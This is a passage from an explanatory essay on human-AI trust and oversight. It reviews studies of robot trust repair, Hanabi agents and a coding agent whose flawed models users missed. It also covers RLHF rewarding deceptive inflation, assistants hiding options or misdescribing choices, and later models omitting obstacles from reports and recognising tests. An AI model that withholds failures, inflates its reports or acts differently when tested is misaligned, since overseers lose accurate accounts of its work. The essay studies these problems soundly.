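Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. Maximizing trust therefore did not maximize team performance, at least in this model. But no people took part in this test, and the model has only one number for trust, so dropping a plastic bottle makes the simulated person doubt the robot's grip on a wine glass. Real people might treat the two as separate skills. They might also realize that the robot was failing on purpose, and would then learn little about its ability from its failures. The researchers chose deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak, whereas a robot that can talk could warn the person that it will probably drop the glass.

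Later researchers have kept the hidden trust variable and given the robot more honest ways to act on it. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the robot can try to collect an object or ask the person for help. People intervened more when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks, and the trust-aware policy outperformed the best policy that ignored trust. Asking for help on a complex task also seemed to raise trust. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) describes a reward that balances team performance against trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes moving from repairing trust to "satisficing", or aiming for enough trust rather than as much as possible.

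### Liking a partner and scoring well with it

People may also dislike a partner that helps them do well. In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two AI agents. One was trained with Other-Play, the method meant to prevent private codes, and the other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules. Scores with the two did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot in every direct comparison except mental workload, on which they were split. They trusted SmartBot more and thought it played better.

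Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far better with the Other-Play agent. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent. Their totals with it were 57, 68 and 70, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

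The 19 experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. SmartBot uses common human conventions, so an expert's hints would have worked as intended. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in scores, but it shows that people's opinions of a partner can differ sharply from their results with it.

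*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people dislike learned agents in general, using 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the results exclude the first game with each agent. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which builds up conventions from the literal meaning of hints, were among the best rated. The Other-Play agent and a learned agent called Any-Play got low ratings, although they had the highest average scores with unfamiliar AI partners. The training method therefore mattered more than whether the agent had learned.

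Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had good reason to care about it, but the correlation between their scores and their ratings of the AI was only 0.35. Excluding an agent that chose its moves at random lowered the correlation to 0.20, which means that scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Some measures of how the agents behaved with other AIs correlated more strongly with the ratings, but these correlations are less certain because there were only eight agents, each with one value per measure.

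Obvious mistakes seem to have hurt the ratings. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move looked questionable. Of the AI's card plays that they flagged this way, 43% were cards the AI should have known would not fit. In games between AIs, such plays made up about 1% of moves or less. Siu and colleagues note that a move can look like a mistake in the short term and still be part of a good long-term plan. They suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to people in advance.

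"Liking" a partner can also mean finding it cooperative during a single task or feeling part of a team with it, a sense that can grow over repeated tasks. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for each. Across three studies with 409 people, both scales distinguished between partners that cooperated well and badly, but neither measures how well the team performs.

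### Delegation, expertise and unseen errors

A misplayed card in Hanabi is visible at once, but an error in office work may stay hidden inside something that looks finished. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. All used the same coding agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, but the participants also included designers, product managers and software engineers.

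The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. Suppose it defines likely leavers as people who attend few meetings. A model given the number of meetings can then identify them almost perfectly without learning anything about who really leaves. The agent would report this failure as an accuracy of 90% or more.

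Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 made this error. None of the 11 noticed, although four were experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognized the problem or deliberately avoided it.

The researchers rated how much each person had directed the work. Those who left more to the agent produced more complete work (a correlation of 0.59) but understood it less well (0.73). One designer sent two prompts and produced everything the task required, but couldn't answer any questions about how the model worked. A data scientist answered all of them but completed only 12.5% of the task.

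Ma and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work. Participants who let the agent build the model scored an average of 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered the process themselves. People who understood their work well scored 62% and the others 51%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Expertise helped some people much more than others. Experts averaged 51% on the questions about their work and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

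People who trusted AI more at the start finished more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. This is expected when failures are hard to see, since nothing in the finished notebook gave a trusting person reason to doubt the work.

Asking people how closely they supervise an agent may not reveal much either. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. Five of the eight experts were more involved than they had said. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the difference, because people had described their usual work. The researchers treat their findings as hypotheses to test, given the small sample, the single task and the time limit.

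### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

A person can be wrong about how much information the AI adds, as well as about what it can do. Suppose the person in the storeroom task has three independent clues. A camera image favours the left room by 4 to 1, and two delivery records each favour the right room by 3 to 1. Together they favour the right room by 9 to 4. The AI has seen only the same camera image, and it recommends the left room at 4 to 1. A person who mistakes this for new evidence counts the image twice and switches to favouring the left room, by 16 to 9.

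Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analysed the double counting it causes, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add the person's trust. In their model, a person choosing between two answers adds up the evidence as

total = ℓ_H + βℓ_A

ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the logarithms of the odds implied by the person's evidence and the AI's. The person chooses according to the sign of the total. Trust is β, and β = 1 means the person takes the AI's evidence at full strength. This is the rule for someone who ignores overlap completely. Someone who allows for it correctly would give shared evidence less weight.

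The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and capability measures how informative the evidence held by each is. Kong and colleagues prove that a person who neglects overlap does worse with the AI than alone when λ is above 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability is less than (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β times the person's. With full trust (β = 1) and 90% overlap, the AI does harm if it is less than 0.8 times as capable as the person. With half trust (β = 0.5) and the same overlap, the threshold falls to 0.6, so some undertrust protects the person.

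The size of the harm is easy to overestimate. Take a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone and an AI that is right 65% of the time, with 90% overlap. The model then gives the following results:

| How the person uses the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 76.0% |
| Adds its evidence at full strength | 75.1% |
| Adds its evidence at half strength | 75.8% |
| Allows correctly for the overlap | Just over 76.0% |

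With full trust, correlation neglect never makes a person more than about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than they would be alone. It could reduce accuracy further if the person trusted the AI too much.

When overlap is high, a more capable AI can make the team do worse, up to a point, because the person has more evidence to count twice. MIT's press release, carried by WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, says that a team with high overlap and neglect does worse than either partner alone. Under the paper's main theorem, however, the team can do worse than one partner but never worse than both.

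Kong and colleagues then analyzed real data similar to Riedl and Weidmann's, from people who answered questions before and after consulting either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. In the 2,199 cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, people's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for people using it, so these people would have been right more often if they had simply accepted its answers.

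These data show little of the harm that the theory describes, and undertrust was the larger problem. The estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the measured level of trust, overlap would have to exceed 86% before even a weak AI could lower accuracy. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that people ignored overlap completely, though they could not say how well people allowed for it.

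Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information and also failed to allow for its correlation with their own. The paper concludes that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Alex Moehring, a co-author, suggested in an interview with MIT IDE that AI systems could instead be trained on information that people are not already using.

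### Transparency as a remedy

If people misjudge an AI because they can't see its failures, the AI could report those failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested this with 54 people who each solved six puzzles with a robot. In three of the puzzles, the robot failed on purpose by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or closing its gripper on nothing. It then either carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or explained the exact failure and apologized. When it explained a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

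People trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged a misplaced piece or a failed grasp. A vague acknowledgement did about as well as a full one, so the repair itself can't explain most of the benefit. When the robot said nothing, some people didn't know whether to help, and one participant said of a misplaced piece, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong."

Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference. Many people had taken the pause for normal processing time, so an apology may have drawn attention to a failure they would have overlooked. Some people liked being asked to help in the vague acknowledgement, while others took the request as a sign that the robot was incompetent.

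People thought the robot was less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first, perhaps because two different faults suggest a wider problem, but their trust did not differ significantly between the two cases. Tabatabaei and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nesset and colleagues, in which trust fell further after a repeated failure if the robot had promised to improve than if it had said nothing.

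These experiments measured how much people trusted the robot, but more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. A robot that detects its mistakes may well deserve more trust, because it or its partner can then correct them. But a robot that detects only a few of its mistakes, and apologizes convincingly for those, could gain more trust than its overall record justifies.

People don't always use the extra information they are given. In the study of 20 professionals, everyone could read the agent's code, and the instructions said that the data did not record who had left. Eight people still couldn't say afterwards whether the data recorded this. Two participants read much of the agent's output closely but scored only 38% for validity. Two others asked the AI to check its own work, but neither discovered that their model's predictions were circular. People who worked in small steps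 and asked questions understood their work better, though most of them finished less of it.

Advice about how much to trust an AI has also had mixed results. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question to choose between their answers. It raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 with Llama. Unlike the rule, real users could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning. Telling people to trust the AI more would therefore have helped with GPT-4o, the stronger model, but might have done harm with Llama.

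In the pantry example, the careless robot is right on 70% of trips, but the cook's count settles at 85%. If the robot reports half of the mistakes the cook would have missed, the count falls to 77.5%, which is still too high because the robot can report only the mistakes it detects. To correct the rest, someone would have to check a sample of trips independently, including those that neither the cook nor the robot thought had gone wrong.

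## When the AI sees more than the person who judges it

In the pantry example, unnoticed mistakes distorted only the cook's trust. If the robot also learns from the cook's ratings, those mistakes will change its behaviour too, because the cook will rate a mistake they miss the same as a success.

Developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have trained their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge what an AI did and the AI learns to do more of what they prefer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

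### What the feedback rewards

In a simple form of RLHF, a person compares two records of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. Let G(s) be the return of record s, meaning the total value to the person of everything that happened in it. The standard model gives the probability that the person prefers s to another record s′ as

P(s preferred to s′) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[G(s) − G(s′)])),

where β sets how consistently the person picks the better record. If β = 1 and s is better by 2, the person picks it 88% of the time. Software can also work backwards from the 88% to the difference of 2. With enough comparisons, it can recover every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

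The standard model assumes that the person sees everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what the software learns when the person sees only an observation o, such as a short log. The person then has a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened, and judges the record by its average return under that belief. Software that still assumes full observation will learn

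G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where o is what the person sees when s happens. This is the return the person believes occurred. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, when it should favour the one with the highest average G, written J. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from the same kind of comparisons.

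Suppose the robot can clean the extractor fan overnight, and the cook rates its work in the morning from a note, without looking at the fan. Half of the robot's attempts damage the fan. A clean fan is worth 6, an untouched one 0, and a damaged one −3 if the robot reports the damage or −5 if it doesn't. When the note doesn't mention the fan, the cook thinks there is a 20% chance that it is damaged and an 80% chance that the robot left it alone, and so values the night's work at −1.

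| What the robot does | True average return | Average return the cook believes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fan alone | 0 | −1 |
| Cleans it and always reports the result | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cleans it and reports only success | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The cook would be best off with the second policy, but their ratings favour the third. Lang and colleagues call this error deceptive inflation. A policy commits this error if, compared with a truly best policy, it has a higher J_obs and makes the person overestimate the return by more on average. Despite the name, the definition doesn't refer to the AI's intentions.

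A cook who thought a missing report meant damage more than 60% of the time would avoid this error, because reporting the damage would then earn the better rating. But suspicion can lead to the opposite error. Suppose cleaning always works and the robot normally writes a note only when something goes wrong. When there is no note, the cook thinks the fan is equally likely to be clean or untouched, and so credits the robot with 3 when the true return is 6. If the robot instead leaves a long photographic record, which takes up time the cook values at 2, the return falls to 4. But the cook can see all of it, so the rating rises from 3 to 4.

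Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The policy makes the person underestimate the return by less, but its true return is lower. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser about last week's work. This gives the adviser a fuller picture than a 15-minute summary would, but it leaves no time to plan what to do next.

Trusting the robot more would not fully solve this either. If the cook assumed that an empty note usually meant a clean fan, the robot would have no reason to leave the long record, but it would earn the same rating without touching the fan. In a similar example where attempts sometimes visibly fail, Lang and colleagues find that feedback from a trusting evaluator favours not attempting the job.

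They also prove that at least one of the two errors must occur whenever ratings lead training away from the truly best policies, provided that each state always produces the same observation. For any policy, the believed return minus the true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A top-rated policy that isn't truly best has a higher believed return and a lower true return than a best policy with worse ratings. Its believed return minus its true return is therefore larger, so either its average overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification.

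The errors would disappear if the cook knew the robot's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. A cook who knew that the robot reported only successes would take a missing report to mean damage, and would correctly value the third policy at 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.2 that people's beliefs are calibrated under the same condition. The condition is especially hard to meet during training, because the feedback keeps changing the policy.

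The theory also assumes that the evaluator's choices follow the formula above, but real people's choices do not. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the theory. Lang and Forré cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate answers and programs.

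### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If the software had accurate information about what the people evaluating the robot hand believed, it could still learn from their mistake. They gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was holding the ball, so the software should reward the hand for holding the ball, not for being in front of it.

Lang and colleagues analyse how much such a correction can recover. Suppose the robot can use a mild cleaner, for a return of 8, or a harsh one, for a return of 4. The cook learns from the note only that the fan is clean, and thinks either cleaner is equally likely to have been used. The cook's feedback therefore reflects only the average return, 6. A cook who valued the mild cleaner at −100 and the harsh one at 112 would give the same feedback. A robot that inferred those values would always use the harsh cleaner, even though its model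 of the cook's beliefs was correct.

In general, the feedback fits any return function of the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that averages to zero under every belief the person might form. In the example, G′ lowers the return of the mild cleaner by 108 and raises that of the harsh one by 108. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, which rules out some changes. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

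A second kind of note could remove the ambiguity. Suppose some notes mention a faint smell of lemon, which makes the cook 90% sure that the robot used the mild cleaner. The cook then values these nights at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. If the robot also knows that the cook values an untouched fan at 0, only returns of 8 and 4 fit both averages. The feedback only needs to come from sufficiently different beliefs, so the cook never has to learn which cleaner the robot used.

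Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of two simulated software tasks, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four versions. Ambiguity explains the failure, though it was also present in one of the successes, which the researchers attribute to luck. They prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The correction can lead to a worse policy than standard training when ambiguity is present.

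A real evaluator is unlikely to have a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how clean the fan is and how many scratches it has. Each feature has a value R to the person. The true return adds up these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present, while the feedback weights them by how strongly the person believes each is present:

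True return = Σ (actual strength of feature × R)

Feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × R)

Suppose the cook gives a score of 6 when they believe the fan is clean and unscratched, and 2 when they believe it is clean with one scratch. The robot can infer that a scratch is worth −4, and therefore that a clean fan with two scratches is worth −2, even if the cook has never seen one. This works even if the cook was wrong about the fan both times, as long as the robot knew what they believed.

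However, if the cook never believes that the fan is scratched, their scores give no information about how much they mind scratches. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs cover the combinations of features, meaning that the feature strengths in every possible outcome are a weighted sum of strengths that the person has believed in at some point.

This approach also covers people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone may read every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. The proof's correctness is then a feature whose believed strength differs from its actual strength, as with an unseen scratch.

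It is hard to find out what the evaluator believes. The software can't simply learn beliefs and values together from the same ratings, because many combinations fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same point about inferring people's goals from their actions. Lang and Forré show that the software can use a richer model of the person instead of a perfect one, as long as the richer model can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI models, whose internal features might translate into human ones, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

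Developers could also reduce the need for a belief model by letting evaluators see more. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few evaluations based on full information, which take more resources, with many based on partial information. In the kitchen, the cook could climb up and inspect the fan on some mornings before rating the robot's work.

### An assistant that shares the person's goal

A robot trained on the cook's ratings is rewarded for what the cook believes happened. An assistant could instead try to do what the cook wants, even if it doesn't know at first what that is. Emmons and colleagues study this case with partially observable assistance games. These are two-player Dec-POMDPs in which the human and the assistant share a reward that only the human fully knows. The assistant's actions can affect what the human sees.

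In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a report of whether the installation worked, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person shouldn't run it and the team earns 0. With one, the person runs it only after a success, and the team earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant turns on error reporting because a false belief would reduce the reward it shares with the person.

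Even when an AI and a person share a goal, it isn't always best for the AI to show everything. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. A full manual, for example, is more informative than a summary written from it alone.

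Interference can help when the assistant knows something it has no other way to communicate. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of five versions of a program. Only one works with their other software, and only the assistant knows which. If the list shows all five, the person has a 20% chance of picking the right one. If the assistant removes the four that won't work, the person will pick the right one every time, even without knowing that the assistant shortened the list.

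An assistant may also have a reason to describe a choice inaccurately if it wants to learn the person's preferences. Suppose the person has to choose between two computers of the same type but different brands, and the assistant will later have to choose a type for them. The wrong brand would lower the person's utility by 1, and the wrong type would lower it by 10. If the assistant presents the current choice as one between two types, the person's answer will reveal which type they prefer. With an accurate description, the person gets the right brand, but the assistant later has to guess the type, which lowers their utility by 5 on average. With the inaccurate description, the person gets the wrong brand half the time, which lowers their utility by 0.5 on average, but the assistant later chooses the right type.

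Finally, less information can make a choice easier for someone who makes mistakes. In another example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. The person follows the same choice formula as before, with β = 1, so they make more mistakes when the options seem close in value.

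| What the person reads | Value of the better setting, as the person sees it | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average of both cases | | | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary hides that some choices matter little, so the person makes fewer mistakes in those cases. The gain is less than 2% and depends on this particular model of human error. Emmons and colleagues say that a long manual is also easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include this. They prove that for every value of β there is a game with such a gain, but the proof doesn't establish how common these games are.

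### Whole policies and open communication

Shortening the list of versions can help the person without contradicting a basic result of decision theory, that free information never makes a single decision maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues explain why by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A person who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions work, which the full list wouldn't show. Removing a single version therefore interferes with observations when considered alone, but the policy of removing exactly the incompatible ones does not.

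"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with the person's observations. Roughly, if a more informative policy is available, the assistant can switch to it and the team loses nothing, because the person can recreate the less informative signal and act on that. If the assistant has no private information, there is also an optimal pair in which none of its individual actions interferes.

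The theorem assumes that the person will do whatever the best joint plan requires, which may be unnatural. In the example with the two computers, the person could use their choice as a code, picking the first computer if they prefer one type and the second if they prefer the other. They would get the wrong brand half the time, so the team would lose 0.5, the same as with the inaccurate description. But the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code in advance. Most people would pick the brand they liked, and then the assistant's best response would be to interfere, even at the level of its whole policy.

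Open communication is a more natural solution. If the assistant can freely tell the person what it knows, it can show the full list of versions and say which one works. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is then always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the person can take observations at face value. Messages from the assistant are not enough in the computer example, because there the person has the private information. If the person can also send messages, they can say which type they prefer, and the team loses nothing.

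These proofs assume that sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff and that each partner understands them. But asking about every preference would take up the person's time. If asking a question lowers the payoff by more than 0.5 in the example, the inaccurate description would still yield a higher payoff, although the calculation leaves out any harm to the person's trust if they find out. Communication also doesn't remove the third reason for interference, because it can arise even when neither partner has private information.

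Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing one of five products to see how these incentives change. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person could see one, and the assistant could sometimes see the other. The assistant could also hide products from the person. When it had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice for the person. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. The simulated person did not consider why products were missing.

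When an assistant and a person each know something the other doesn't, that can also change when the assistant should defer, since either may know of a reason the other's preferred action is a mistake.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell users when they have withheld something and let them override that decision. With the shortened list, the assistant could show the line "four incompatible versions hidden" and an option to display them. This would keep most of the benefit and let the user catch the assistant's mistakes.

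### Obstacles missing from agents' reports

People who use current agents often judge a long piece of work from the agent's short report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that in two tests, the new models failed to report obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

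This was an exception to the models' other results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety documentation, reports that OpenAI found both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A model can therefore work about as well as before while giving users a poorer account of what went wrong.

An omission doesn't show why the model left something out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", but a model could fail to mention a missing file because it lost track of the problem, treated it as minor or thought it had found a way round it. Lang and colleagues' theory suggests that evaluators may also have encouraged omissions by giving better ratings to reports that didn't mention problems. This could happen without any intention to mislead, and the test results alone can't show whether it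 did.

If a new version of an agent mentions fewer of the obstacles it meets, for whatever reason, users can conclude less from a report that mentions none. Suppose one job in five meets an obstacle. If the old version mentions 90% of them, about 2.4% of its reports that mention no obstacle omit one. If the new version mentions only 70%, the figure rises to about 7%. A user who reads the new reports as they read the old ones will overestimate how well the work went.

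The Codex instructions address this by changing what the agent reports. People who use the models through other software may need to write similar instructions. It is also hard to know how well test results predict everyday use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects problems like this to make evaluations more misleading over time. As with the pantry trips, users would get more direct evidence by independently checking a sample of reports.
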